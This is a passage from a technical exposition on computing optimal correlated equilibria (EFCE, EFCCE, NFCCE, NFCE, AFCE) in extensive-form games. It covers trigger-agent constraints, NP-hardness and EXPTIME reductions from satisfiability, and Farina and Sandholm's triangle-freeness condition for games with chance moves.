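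The bargaining game between a smuggler and a sheriff relies on passwords instead. The smuggler loads some illegal items and then offers bribes over several rounds, but only the last offer counts. With at most five items and a single round, the best EFCE gives the smuggler 2.28 and the sheriff 1.26. A second round raises these payoffs to 8 and 2, because the first offer can then serve as a password that the smuggler learns only after loading the recommended cargo. A smuggler who loads something else must guess the password from three possible offers, and the sheriff inspects the cargo if the guess is wrong.

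### Triggers

The constraints for the coarse equilibria, in which players decide whether to commit before seeing a recommendation, have the same structure. To state them together, researchers use trigger agents, which *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* credits to Gordon and colleagues (2008) and Dudík and Gordon (2009). A trigger agent is an imaginary player who obeys recommendations until a particular trigger event, then follows a fixed plan of their own. A distribution is an equilibrium if no trigger agent earns more than a player who always obeys.

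For the EFCE, the trigger is reading c at h. The agent and an obedient player get the same payoff whenever play misses h or the mediator recommends a different move there, so these cases cancel out of the comparison. What remains for player 1 is

Σ a_ℓ·z(σ_h c, τ_ℓ)·y_ℓ ≤ u(σ_h c).

The sum runs over all leaves ℓ beyond h. Here a_ℓ is player 1's payoff at ℓ, τ_ℓ is player 2's sequence there, and y_ℓ is the probability that the agent's plan makes the moves from h to ℓ. The values v express the requirement that this holds for every plan.

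Zhang and colleagues obtain the other two concepts by changing the trigger:

| Concept | Trigger | Row of z that the deviator faces | Payoff that deviating must not exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFCE | Reading c at h | σ_h c | u(σ_h c) |
| EFCCE | Reaching h | σ_h | Sum of u(σ_h c) over the moves c at h |
| NFCCE | Start of the game | ∅ | u(∅) |

In an EFCCE, the deviator has not yet seen the recommendation at h, so the row for σ_h replaces the row for σ_h c. In an NFCCE, the deviator knows only the mediator's overall distribution, so the first row applies.

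An NFCE does not fit this scheme, because player 1, on hearing "In, then C", can use the recommendation for h₁ when deciding at h₀, whereas a trigger at h₀ can depend only on the recommendation at h₀. In this small example, the table still contains the probabilities needed for an NFCE, because each reduced strategy of player 1 is a single sequence.

### The programs for coarse equilibria

Coarser concepts have fewer triggers, so their linear programs are smaller. An EFCE needs one trigger for every move, an EFCCE one for every information set, and an NFCCE one for every player. In the example, the number of inequalities for v falls from 16 for an EFCE to 8 for an EFCCE and 6 for an NFCCE. The constraints that define V are the same for all three.

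The best EFCCE in the example still has a total of 10.5. At h₁ and k, the deviator has only two moves and no later decisions, so refusing to commit matters only when the mediator would have recommended the other move. The constraints there are therefore the same as for the EFCE, including the two used to prove the upper bound.

In the NFCCE program, player 1's constraint at h₁ disappears. Both players' other constraints stay as they were in the EFCCE, because h₀ is player 1's first information set and k is player 2's only one. The best total rises to 185/17, or about 10.88, with these recommendations:

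- In and C to player 1, with C to player 2, with probability 10/17;
- In and D to player 1, with C to player 2, with probability 5/17;
- Out to player 1, with D to player 2, with probability 2/17.

Player 1 gets 105/17, or about 6.18, and player 2 gets 80/17, or about 4.71. When the mediator recommends In, player 2 always plays C, so player 1 would choose D if it could still depart from the recommendation at h₁. In an NFCCE, however, player 1 has to refuse before the game, without knowing whether the mediator has drawn Out. If player 1 refuses and plays In and then D, it gets 7 with probability 15/17. With probability 2/17 the mediator has drawn Out, player 2 also plays D, and player 1 gets 0. The average is 105/17, the same as from committing. The mediator sometimes recommends Out, which slightly lowers the total payoff, so that player 1 gains nothing from this plan.

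Farina and colleagues solved all three programs for several games with the commercial solver Gurobi on a machine with 64 cores and 512 GB of memory. Some of the run times were:

| Game | Relevant pairs | NFCCE | EFCCE | EFCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler and sheriff, small | 96,000 | 2 s | 2 s | 10 s |
| Smuggler and sheriff, medium | 13 million | 13 min | 1 h 34 min | 6 h 26 min |
| Battleship, 3 × 2 squares, four rounds | 26 million | 26 min | 1 h 3 min | 2 h 57 min |
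| Smuggler and sheriff, large | 53 million | 6 h 32 min | 11 h 59 min | Out of memory |

The three programs in each row use the same correlation plan, so the differences come from the incentive constraints. For the NFCCE, the new program was also faster than the two earlier algorithms of Celli and colleagues. On a small Battleship game, it took 0.36 seconds, while the faster of the two took 25 seconds and the other, which has a polynomial-time guarantee, took 30 minutes.

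Farina and colleagues suggest using the EFCCE, which is easier to compute, in place of the EFCE when an algorithm needs only an upper bound on the best total. The solution may not be an EFCE. Ling and Fang measure such failures by exploitability, which is the best payoff from deviating at a trigger minus the payoff from obeying. A correlation plan is an EFCE if this number is zero or less at every trigger. In the example, if the plan always recommends In and C to player 1 and C to player 2, the exploitability is 1 for each player who is recommended C.

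No linear program of this kind exists for agent-form equilibria unless P = NP. Cheval and colleagues' NP-completeness result for the AFCE also applies to its coarse version.

For the EFCE, EFCCE and NFCCE, the incentive constraints remain linear and polynomial in number when the game has chance moves, if we multiply each payoff by the chance probabilities on the path to its leaf. The same is true with more players if z has an entry for each relevant combination of their sequences. Zhang and colleagues conclude that any linear description of Ξ gives an algorithm that finds the best equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the tree and of that description.

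## Why is the best equilibrium hard to find through the normal form, or when there are chance moves?

Von Stengel and Forges proved in *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* that finding the best EFCE is NP-hard in two-player games with chance moves (Theorem 1.3). They also proved that finding the best NFCE, in which players learn their whole strategies before play, is NP-hard even in two-player games without chance moves (Theorem 1.2). For those games, their linear program finds the best EFCE in polynomial time.

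Both proofs turn a logical formula into a game. The formula is a list of clauses, each clause is a list of literals, and each literal is a variable or its negation. A formula is satisfiable if its variables can be set to true or false so that every clause has at least one true literal. Deciding whether this is possible is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which is NP-hard even if no clause has more than three literals. A fast algorithm for finding the best equilibrium of every such game would therefore also solve SAT.

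Complexity theorists usually study the yes-or-no version of the question, called the threshold problem, which is to decide whether the game has an equilibrium whose total payoff is at least a given number.

### A game in which chance picks the clause

For a formula with n clauses, chance picks each clause with probability 1/n. Player 2 sees the clause and picks one of its literals. Player 1 sees only which variable the literal contains, and declares that variable true or false. Both players get 1 if the declaration makes the literal true and 0 otherwise.

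Player 1 has one information set per variable, so a strategy of player 1 is a complete truth assignment. Player 1 sees neither the clause nor whether the literal is negated, so the declaration cannot depend on either. A strategy of player 2 picks one literal from every clause. The tree has two leaves for each literal in the formula, so it is not much larger than the formula.

If the formula is satisfiable, player 1 can use a satisfying assignment and player 2 can pick a true literal in every clause, so both get 1 for certain. If it is not satisfiable, every assignment leaves at least one clause without a true literal. Chance picks that clause with probability 1/n, so no pair of strategies gives the players an expected payoff above 1 − 1/n. A mediator can only randomize over such pairs, so it cannot do better.

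If the four clauses are "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y", every assignment makes exactly three of them true, so the best expected payoff is 3/4 for each player.

The difficulty comes entirely from coordinating the two strategies, not from the incentive constraints. Since the players share every payoff, a pair of strategies that maximises the common payoff is a Nash equilibrium, and therefore also an NFCE, an EFCE, an AFCE and an equilibrium of each coarse kind. The best payoff in this game is the same for all these concepts, so the threshold problem is NP-hard for all of them.

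The linear program over V misses this difficulty. In the example, consider a table in which player 2 picks each literal of a clause with probability 1/2, and the literal is true whenever player 2 picks it. For the clause "x or y", the joint probabilities are

| | Player 2 picks x | Player 2 picks y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 declares x true | 1/2 | 0 |
| Player 1 declares x false | 0 | 1/2 |
| Player 1 declares y true | 0 | 1/2 |
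| Player 1 declares y false | 1/2 | 0 |

The other three clauses have similar entries. Each variable is true with probability 1/2 in all four clauses, so every row and column equation holds. The table therefore belongs to V and gives both players a payoff of 1, although no mediator can achieve more than 3/4. Such a table exists for any formula whose clauses each contain at least two different variables, so the program returns 1 for these formulas whether or not they are satisfiable.

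Chu and Halpern (2001) had already published a closely related proof in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*. They studied teams with a common goal, such as pilots from one airline who choose their own routes. In their game, chance picks a clause and one of its three literals. Player 1 sees the literal's variable and declares its value, while player 2 sees the clause and must name the literal that chance picked. Both players get 3 if player 2 names the right literal and player 1 has made it true, and 0 otherwise. Player 2 is right a third of the time, so the highest possible expected payoff is again 1, and the players can reach it exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

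Each player in this version moves only once and doesn't see the other's move. Chu and Halpern also show that the problem stays hard with very little hidden information, when each variable occurs in at most three clauses and so neither player ever has more than three of chance's choices to consider.

Even a nearly optimal equilibrium can be hard to find. In the game of von Stengel and Forges, the best payoff equals the largest share of the clauses that one assignment can satisfy. Chu and Halpern note that, by essentially the same argument, it is NP-hard to guarantee a payoff within some fixed fraction of the best.

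### A third player in place of chance

Chu and Halpern point out that games with common payoffs and no chance moves are easy to solve, however many players there are. The players find the leaf with the highest payoff and follow the path to it. For the problem to be hard, a third player who picks the clause must therefore have different interests from the other two.

One way to do this is to give player 3 a payoff of 1 if the literal is false and 0 if it is true, and leave the other payoffs unchanged. The total payoff is then 2 for a true literal and 1 for a false one.

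If the formula is satisfiable, the mediator recommends a satisfying assignment to player 1 and a true literal in every clause to player 2. The total payoff is then 2. Player 3 gets 0 from every clause, so they have no reason to deviate from the recommended clause.

If the formula is not satisfiable, every pair of strategies that the mediator draws for players 1 and 2 fails on at least one clause. Player 3 can ignore the recommendation, pick a clause at random and get at least 1/n on average. In an equilibrium, obeying must be at least as good, so the literal must be false with probability at least 1/n. The total is then at most 2 − 1/n.

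This argument also applies to every kind of correlated equilibrium considered so far, because Player 3 has only one information set and can make the same deviation whether they decide to disobey before or after receiving the recommendation. Finding the best EFCE is therefore NP-hard with three players and no chance moves. Unless P = NP, the guarantee that V equals Ξ does not extend to a tractable description for three players.

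### Whole strategies reveal too much

With two players and no chance moves, player 2 has to pick the clause as well as the literal. The mediator could then always recommend a clause that is easy to satisfy, which would make the game useless for deciding SAT. To prevent this, von Stengel and Forges add a pursuit game in which player 1 can gain if player 2's choice of clause is too predictable.

Player 1 either goes in or stays out and names one of the n clauses. Player 2 picks a clause without knowing what player 1 has done.

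- If player 1 stayed out, player 1 gets 2 − 2n if both chose the same clause and 2 if they chose different ones. It is enough to make this part of the game zero-sum, with player 2 as the pursuer.
- If player 1 went in, player 2 picks a literal from the clause, and player 1 sees its variable and declares it true or false. Both get 1 if the literal is true and 0 if it is false.

The highest possible total is 2, and it requires that player 1 always goes in and the literal is always true. Suppose an NFCE achieves this. Before play, player 1 learns a whole strategy, which consists of "in" and a complete truth assignment. Let p_i be the probability that player 2 picks clause i, given that strategy. If player 1 stays out and names clause i instead, the expected payoff is

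2·(1 − p_i) + (2 − 2n)·p_i = 2 − 2n·p_i.

Obeying gives a payoff of 1, so p_i must be at least 1/(2n) for every clause. Each clause therefore occurs with positive probability together with the same assignment. Since the literal is always true, this assignment satisfies every clause.

Conversely, if the formula is satisfiable, the mediator can recommend "in" and a satisfying assignment to player 1, and recommend each clause to player 2 with probability 1/n, together with a true literal. Staying out would then give player 1 an expected payoff of 0, so player 1 obeys. The best NFCE therefore has a total payoff of 2 if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

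The same inequality gives an upper bound for unsatisfiable formulas. Let s be the probability that the literal is true, given player 1's recommended strategy. Some clause i is false under the assignment, so p_i ≤ 1 − s, while the incentive constraint requires 2 − 2n·p_i ≤ s. Together these give s ≤ 1 − 1/(2n − 1), so no NFCE has a total above 2 − 2/(2n − 1).

The best total for an EFCE in this game is always 2. The mediator picks a clause at random, then one of its literals, and then a truth assignment that makes this literal true. The assignment may differ from clause to clause, so the formula does not need to be satisfiable. Player 1's first envelope contains only "in", so player 1 learns nothing about the clause from it, and staying out would again yield 0 on average. Player 1 might learn more from the envelope with the truth value, but opens it only after going in, when it is too late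 to name a clause.

The smallest example has just two contradictory clauses, "x" and "not x". Its normal form is

| | Player 2 picks "x" | Player 2 picks "not x" |
|---|---|---|
| In, declare x true | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| In, declare x false | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Out, name "x" | −2, 2 | 2, −2 |
| Out, name "not x" | 2, −2 | −2, 2 |

In the best EFCE, the mediator tosses a coin between the two cells that pay 1 to each player. This is not an NFCE, because a player 1 who learns "in, declare x true" in advance knows that player 2 will pick "x", and gets 2 by staying out and naming "not x". To keep player 1 in, the mediator has to make player 2's choice less certain, and the best it can do is let the recommendations match with probability 2/3. Player 1 then gets 2/3 by obeying and 2·(2/3) − 2·(1/3) = 2/3 by staying out. The players' total payoff is 4/3, which is the upper bound for n = 2.

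The timing of the recommendations thus changes how many different sets of recommendations a player may know when deciding whether to obey. In an EFCE, player 1 knows one sequence of recommended moves, and there are no more sequences than nodes in the tree. In an NFCE, player 1 knows a truth value for every variable, and 20 variables have more than a million combinations. The mediator has to keep player 2's clause uncertain given each combination it recommends, and one such combination can encode the answer to a SAT problem. The correlation plan cannot express this condition because it has no row for "declare x true" and "declare y true" together.

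### When the normal form still works

The NFCCE also concerns whole strategies, but the best NFCCE can be found in polynomial time in two-player games without chance moves. Celli and colleagues proved this by working directly with the normal form, before the sequence-form program for the NFCCE was available.

The linear program has a variable μ(p,q) for every pair of strategies, so the number of variables is exponential. But the value of a deviation in an NFCCE depends only on the opponent's overall distribution of strategies, so the sequence form can express the incentive constraints compactly. The program has only three more constraints than the players have sequences.

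The dual program has few variables and exponentially many constraints. The ellipsoid method, an algorithm for linear programs, can solve it without listing the constraints if a subroutine can always find a constraint that the current solution violates or confirm that there is none. The subroutine has to find the pair (p,q) that minimises or maximises a weighted sum. One part of this sum depends on where p and q lead together, and the rest splits into a part that depends only on p and a part that depends only on q.

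Without chance moves, every pair of strategies leads to a single leaf. The subroutine can therefore take each leaf in turn and choose the best p and the best q separately among the strategies that allow play to reach it. With chance moves, one pair may lead to many leaves, so the subroutine can no longer choose p and q separately. Celli and colleagues show that finding the optimal NFCCE is then NP-hard, as it is with three or more players.

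This approach fails at the first step for the NFCE. The program has incentive constraints for every strategy the mediator might recommend, so its dual also has exponentially many variables.

### Agents who obey after a deviation

In an AFCE, a player who departs from one recommendation obeys the later ones. To answer the 2008 question about the best AFCE in two-player games without chance moves, Cheval and colleagues used another game built from a formula.

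One player, the spoiler, either ends the game or picks a clause and then a literal from it. The other player sees only the literal's variable and declares it true or false. If this makes the literal true, or if the spoiler ends the game, the spoiler gets −1 and the other player gets 2. Otherwise both get 0, so the highest possible total is 1.

If the formula is satisfiable, the mediator recommends that the spoiler end the game. It also recommends a satisfying assignment to the other player and, for each clause, recommends that the spoiler choose a literal that this assignment makes true. A spoiler who picks a clause instead of ending the game has to follow the next recommendation and choose the true literal, which again pays −1. The recommendations therefore form an AFCE with a total of 1.

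If the formula is not satisfiable, every draw leaves some clause without a true literal. The spoiler can then pick a clause at random and obey afterward, which gives 0 with probability at least 1/n and is better than a certain −1. So no AFCE has a total of 1. The same deviation works if the spoiler must decide before reading the recommendation, so the result also holds for the coarse version, the AFCCE.

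The game does not encode SAT for the EFCE, because a spoiler who deviates can then choose any literal in the clause. For example, setting both variables to true satisfies the clauses "x" and "not x or y", but a deviating spoiler can pick "not x" from the second clause and get 0. To hold the spoiler to −1, the mediator would have to make every literal in the formula true, which is possible exactly when no variable appears both with and without a negation. This is easy to check. Removing the spoiler's freedom to continue the deviation enlarges the set of equilibria but makes the best one harder to find.

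### Why the other problems are no harder than NP

A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. The threshold problem belongs to NP if, whenever some equilibrium meets the threshold, there is a short proof of this that can be checked efficiently. A full listing of the distribution μ is not always short enough, since μ may give positive probability to exponentially many strategy combinations.

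Cheval and colleagues solved this for the EFCE, EFCCE, NFCCE, AFCE and AFCCE, with any number of players and with chance moves. They first list the joint probabilities that matter. For each leaf, the list includes the probability that the mediator recommends the moves leading to it. For each way to reach that leaf after a deviation, it includes the probability that the deviator has received certain recommendations while the other players' recommendations lead to the leaf. For an EFCE, the list has at most n·I·L·A entries, where n is now the number of players, I the number of information sets, L the number of leaves and A the number of moves.

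Cheval and colleagues build this list starting from the leaves, so it includes only combinations of sequences that appear in a payoff or an incentive constraint. An obvious extension of the correlation plan to n players would instead include every combination of n sequences in which each pair is relevant, and there can be exponentially many of these.

If the list of joint probabilities has n entries, then by Carathéodory's theorem some distribution over at most n + 1 strategy combinations gives the same list. The short proof consists of these combinations, without their probabilities. To check it, a computer solves a linear program whose only unknowns are the combinations' probabilities. Each combination consists of definite strategies, so the computer can calculate its contribution to every payoff and constraint directly, without needing inequalities that describe the polytope Ξ.

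Finding the right combinations of strategies remains hard. In the game where chance picks a clause, a single pair of strategies is enough to show that both players can get a payoff of 1, but finding that pair means finding a satisfying assignment.

### Normal-form equilibria with many players

The same compression fails for the NFCE because its incentive constraints apply to each whole strategy the mediator recommends. Cheval and colleagues built games in which the best NFCE must mix over exponentially many strategy combinations. They used these games to prove that the NFCE threshold problem is PSPACE-hard when the number of players is part of the input. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger.

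A simpler version of their proof concerns tautologies, which are formulas that every truth assignment satisfies. The formula is now a list of terms, and an assignment satisfies it if all the literals in at least one term are true. The game has an assignment player, a formula player and one player for each variable. Chance picks one of several short tests. In each test, the assignment player first declares one variable true or false, knowing only which variable it is. One other player then moves, and the game ends.

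| Test | Next move | What the mediator needs for a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | The formula player names a term without knowing which variable chance picked | The term agrees with the whole assignment |
| Knowledge | The player for variable i states the value of an earlier variable | This player's strategy contains the values of all earlier variables |
| Doubt | The player for variable i accepts 0 or bets on the value of variable i, to win or lose 1 | This player never bets |

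The mediator's objective is 1 when a test succeeds and 0 when it fails. The compatibility tests ensure that the mediator recommends only assignments that satisfy the formula. The player for variable i reads a whole strategy before the game, including the answers for the knowledge tests, and so knows the values of all earlier variables even if chance picks the doubt test. If these values helped at all to predict variable i, the player would bet.

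The first variable must therefore be true with probability 1/2, the second must be true with probability 1/2 given the first, and so on. With m variables, each of the 2^m assignments must have probability 2^(−m). For 20 variables, there are more than a million assignments. All of them must satisfy the formula, so the mediator can achieve a perfect score exactly when the formula is a tautology.

With sealed envelopes, a player who faces the doubt test has opened only the envelope with the recommendation not to bet. The values of the earlier variables are in other envelopes. The mediator then only has to make each variable true half the time, and two opposite assignments are enough if both satisfy the formula.

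To prove PSPACE-hardness, Cheval and colleagues start from statements that for every value of the first variable there is a value of the second such that, for every value of the third, and so on, a formula holds. They remove the doubt test for the "there is" variables. The mediator may then choose those values freely, but both values of each "for every" variable must still follow every combination of earlier values that the mediator uses. A perfect score is possible exactly when the quantified statement is true, and deciding whether such statements are true is known to be PSPACE-hard.

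Florian Horn has since strengthened the lower bound from PSPACE to EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* cites his 2026 preprint, *The threshold problem for NFCE in extensive-form games with chance is ExpTime-complete*, for this result. The upper bound comes from writing out the normal form and solving a linear program over it. EXPTIME-hardness is stronger evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness because it rules out a polynomial-time algorithm whether or not P equals NP.

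### The threshold problem by concept and type of game

| Concept | Two players, no chance | Two players, chance | Any number of players, no chance | Any number of players, chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFCE, EFCCE, NFCCE | Polynomial time | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| AFCE, AFCCE | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| NFCE | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | EXPTIME-complete |
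| Nash | NP-complete | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |

These entries describe the hardest games of each type, and some families of games with chance moves still have polynomial-time algorithms. The entries also apply only to finding the best equilibrium. Finding any one EFCE, for example, takes polynomial time in all four columns.

The NFCE row has the largest gaps. The first version of Cheval and colleagues' paper, posted in July 2025, claimed PSPACE-hardness for multiplayer games with or without chance moves. To remove the chance moves, they had generalised the gadget that von Stengel and Forges used to prove NP-hardness in two-player games. They later found that this generalisation was not sufficient and, in the July 2026 revision, withdrew the claim for games without chance moves. NP-hardness is therefore still the best lower bound in the table for these games, while the only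 general upper bound is exponential time. Cheval and colleagues suggest first looking for two-player games without chance moves in which the best NFCE has to mix over exponentially many strategy pairs.

The class ∃ℝ in the last row contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It lies between NP and PSPACE. Cheval and colleagues show that the threshold problem for Nash equilibria is in ∃ℝ by using one variable for the probability of each move in a behaviour strategy. Expected payoffs are then polynomials in these variables, and the best-response conditions add only a modest number of inequalities.

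In a game given as a table, the best correlated equilibrium can be found with a linear program, while finding the best Nash equilibrium is NP-hard. In game trees with many players and chance moves, the best normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE) is harder to find than the best Nash equilibrium, unless ∃ℝ and EXPTIME are equal. By Kuhn's theorem, independent players can describe a very large mixture of strategies with one probability per move, but a mediator who reveals whole strategies may have no comparably short description of the best equilibrium.

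## Which games with chance moves can still be solved in polynomial time?

Finding the best EFCE is NP-hard in general for two-player games with chance moves, but many such games are not hard. Farina and Sandholm found a condition, triangle-freeness, that guarantees V = Ξ, so the linear program over V finds the best EFCE in polynomial time. The condition holds in all two-player games without chance moves, all those in which both players see the result of every chance move, and some in which only one player sees the result.

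### The forbidden pattern

The condition concerns parallel information sets, which follow the same sequence of the player's own moves. A two-player game is triangle-free if it does not contain two distinct information sets h and h′ of player 1 with σ_h = σ_h′, and two distinct information sets k and k′ of player 2 with τ_k = τ_k′, such that

h is connected to k, h is connected to k′, and h′ is connected to k′.

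The forbidden pattern in a triangle-free game is a chain of connected information sets, k – h – k′ – h′. Three information sets can never form a triangle, because every connection joins sets of different players.

Farina and Sandholm illustrate the condition with three small games. Each begins with a coin toss, after which player 1 and then player 2 choose left or right once.

| What the players see | Connected information sets | Triangle-free? |
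|---|---|---|
| Player 1 sees the coin, player 2 sees nothing | Player 2's only set with both of player 1's | Yes |
| Both see the coin, but player 2 does not see player 1's move | The two heads sets, and the two tails sets | Yes |
| Player 1 sees the coin, player 2 sees only player 1's move | Each of player 1's sets with each of player 2's | No |

The first game passes because player 2 has only one information set, and the chain requires two. The second passes because the chain would have to connect an information set reached after heads to one reached after tails, and no such connection exists. The third game fails because it contains the chain. It has the same structure as the signalling game, with the coin in place of the student's type.

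A computer can check the condition quickly. Suppose we take player 1's information sets that follow a sequence σ and player 2's that follow a sequence τ, and draw a line between any two that are connected. The game is triangle-free if, for every choice of σ and τ, each line has at least one end with no other line. The lines then form separate stars, each with one set at the centre and one or more others joined only to it.

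The condition also excludes the hard cases of the game in which chance picks a clause. In that game, player 1 has one information set per variable, player 2 has one per clause, and a variable's set is connected to a clause's set if the variable occurs in the clause. If the game is triangle-free, a clause with two or more variables shares none of them with other clauses, so it can be made true separately. The formula is then satisfiable unless it contains both of the one-variable clauses "x" and "not x" for some variable x.

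### Public and private chance moves

A chance move is public if both players see its result. If all chance moves are public, every node in an information set follows the same list of chance results, because the players remember what they have seen.

To prove that such a game is triangle-free, suppose that h is connected to k and h′ to k′, where h and h′ are parallel and so are k and k′. Take a path through h and k and another through h′ and k′, and let w be the node where the two paths split. No path passes through both h and h′, because the sequence leading to the later one would be longer. The same is true of k and k′, so all four sets lie below w on these paths. If player 1 moved at w, the sequences leading to h and h′ would differ, and if player 2 moved there, the sequences leading to k and k′ would differ. Neither is possible because the sets in each pair are parallel, so w must be a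 chance node.

The lists of chance results for h and k′ agree up to w and then differ. Along any path, the list at a later node extends the list at an earlier one, so no path passes through both h and k′. The third connection in the forbidden pattern is therefore missing.

A game without chance moves cannot have even the first two connections, because w would have to be a chance node. Farina, Ling and colleagues had proved this restricted case a year earlier.

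A game with private chance moves can still be solved in polynomial time if one of the players has no parallel information sets. Suppose player 2 remembers their own moves but never observes anything else. Then only one information set of player 2 follows each sequence τ, and the game is triangle-free no matter how much player 1 learns about the chance moves. The first of the three small games is the simplest example.

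In most card games, both players receive private information, and this usually produces the chain. In Kuhn poker, each player holds one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Player 1's information set for the jack is connected to player 2's sets for the queen and the king after the same opening bet, and player 1's set for the king is connected to player 2's set for the queen. These connections violate the condition.

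### Filling in the table

The proof that V equals Ξ in triangle-free games starts by filling in a table z one step at a time. Each step either splits an entry among the moves at an information set or adds up existing entries. The hard part is finding an order in which the unused equations hold automatically.

Farina and colleagues had introduced an operation called scaled extension to describe such steps in games without chance moves. Let X be a set of partly filled tables, let Y be another fixed set, and let s(x) be a non-negative number that depends linearly on the table x. The scaled extension of X with Y is

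X ◁ Y = {(x,y) : x ∈ X and y ∈ s(x)·Y}.

When an entry is split among n moves, s(x) is that entry and Y is the simplex Δⁿ, the set of lists of n non-negative numbers that add up to 1. When entries are added together, s(x) is their sum and Y contains only the number 1, so there is nothing to choose.

A chain of splits is enough to construct a single player's realisation plans, but the polytope V also needs additions, as the first of the three small games shows. In that game, player 1 sees the coin and chooses L or R, and player 2 chooses l or r without seeing anything. One way to fill in the table is as follows.

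1. Set z(∅,∅) = 1.
2. Split this entry at player 2's information set, for example into z(∅,l) = 3/4 and z(∅,r) = 1/4.
3. Split each of these two entries at player 1's heads set, and again at the tails set. The 3/4 in column l could become 1/2 and 1/4 after heads, and 1/4 and 1/2 after tails. In column r, let player 1 always choose L.
4. Add up each of the four lower rows to obtain its entry in the first column.

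The result is

| | ∅ | l | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Heads, L | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Heads, R | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Tails, L | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Tails, R | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Two equations remain, which say that the two heads entries in the first column add up to 1 and that the two tails entries do as well. Both hold whatever numbers we choose in steps 2 and 3, because the heads entries in columns l and r add up to 3/4 and 1/4, and so do the tails entries. The procedure used five splits and four additions, so

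V = {1} ◁ Δ² ◁ Δ² ◁ Δ² ◁ Δ² ◁ Δ² ◁ {1} ◁ {1} ◁ {1} ◁ {1}.

The order matters, as in the earlier example without chance moves. If we began at player 1's two information sets, column l could have different totals in the heads rows and the tails rows.

In the second small game, where both players see the coin, we can fill in the entries for heads and tails separately. For heads, we split z(∅,∅) = 1 between player 1's moves, split each of the two resulting rows between player 2's moves, and add up the columns. This gives eight entries, and doing the same for tails gives eight more. Together with z(∅,∅), these are the game's 17 relevant pairs. For either side of the coin, we could equally well start with player 2's moves.

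### Which information set to split first

In a larger tree, the same steps must be repeated for every relevant pair (σ,τ), starting from (∅,∅). Farina and Sandholm choose the order by comparing ranks. The rank of a player 1 information set directly after σ is the number of player 2's information sets directly after τ that are connected to it. The ranks of player 2's sets are defined the same way, with the players swapped.

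For each pair of connected sets, the algorithm branches on the one with the higher rank, meaning it first splits z(σ,τ) among the moves at that set. If both have rank 1, it can branch on either. In the first small game, player 2's set has rank 2 and player 1's sets have rank 1, so player 2's moves came first.

Triangle-freeness ensures that at least one of two connected sets always has rank 1. The algorithm therefore branches on the centre of each star and never on two sets that are connected to each other. It then goes on as follows:

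- It repeats the procedure for each new pair created by the split. This fills in the entries that combine a move at the centre with the moves at the other sets in the star.
- It adds up these entries over the moves at the centre, which gives the other sets' own entries alongside σ or τ.
- If a set has rank 0, there are no such entries to add up, so the algorithm splits z(σ,τ) among its moves directly.

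The additions also cover information sets further down the tree. A later set can be connected to the centre only if the earlier set that leads to it is connected too, and each set outside the centre belongs to just one star. Therefore, no second centre can give a different total.

Without chance moves, there is at most one star for each pair (σ,τ). Chance moves can create several, such as the separate stars for heads and tails in the second small game. The algorithm uses the ranks to choose a centre for each star.

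The third small game has no centres to choose. In terms of the signalling game, the student has one information set for each type and the professor has one for each signal, and all four sets have rank 2. Suppose we branch on the professor's set for X, fill in those columns, and add up the rows. Each of the student's four moves now has an entry in the first column, say 1/2. We still have to split these four entries between accepting and refusing Y. If the professor accepts Y in both rows for the good student and refuses it in both rows for the bad student, the entries for "accept Y" add up to 1 over the good student's rows and 0 over the bad student's. The column equations for "accept Y" require these totals to be equal, so this split violates them.

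Beginning with another set only moves the conflict elsewhere, because the connections form a closed loop.

### From the filling order to the linear program

If (x,y) is a vertex of the set of tables after a step in a chain of scaled extensions, then x was a vertex before that step. Otherwise x would be the midpoint of two other tables. Extending both in the same proportions as x would make (x,y) the midpoint of the two results, so (x,y) could not be a vertex.

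We start with a single entry of 1, so we can assume that x contains only zeros and ones and check the two kinds of step:

- If we split a 0, all the new entries are 0. If we split a 1, the new entries form a vertex of the simplex, so one of them is 1 and the rest are 0.
- If we add up entries, the result is a whole number. It cannot exceed 1, because it is one of several non-negative entries that add up to an entry already in the table.

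Every vertex of V therefore consists of zeros and ones. By Farina and Sandholm's integrality theorem, V equals Ξ exactly when all its vertices have this form, so a mediator can produce every table in V.

The theorem also explains why no other order would work for the third small game. If any chain of splits and additions produced V, every vertex of V would have only 0s and 1s as entries. But the table that no mediator can produce in the signalling game is a vertex of V, and some of its entries are 1/2.

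Since V equals Ξ in every triangle-free game, the linear programs for the EFCE, EFCCE and NFCCE find the best equilibrium of each kind. The result does not help with the NFCE or the AFCE, which are hard even without chance moves.

The mediator can turn the solution into envelopes by following the filling order and drawing one move at each split, using the same kind of fraction as the drawing algorithm of von Stengel and Forges. In the table above, the mediator draws l with probability 3/4. After l, it draws L for the heads envelope with probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3 and, independently, L for the tails envelope with probability (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. Each full set of draws produces a zero-one table, which specifies a definite pair of strategies. These tables average to z because each split has the right average and addition preserves averages.

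### The test on Goofspiel

Farina and Sandholm tested the decomposition on Goofspiel, a bidding game. Each player has a hand of numbered cards, and prize cards are drawn one at a time in random order. Both players see the prize, then each bids a card from their hand without seeing the other's bid. The only chance moves are these public draws, so the game is triangle-free.

The game would also be triangle-free if its tree began with one hidden shuffle of all the prizes. The shuffle would not be a public chance move, but triangle-freeness depends only on the players' information sets and the connections between them, which would stay the same.

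The tests used hands of three, four and five cards. Even with five cards, which produce 36 million relevant pairs, the algorithm decomposed V in 43.8 seconds.

The linear program uses only the equations that define V, so it does not need the decomposition. A conference reviewer of Farina and Sandholm's paper pointed out that one could already have run the linear program on these games, but without a proof that the answer was right. The decomposition is more useful for the faster iterative algorithms that replace the linear program in very large games.

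### How many games pass, and whether the condition is necessary

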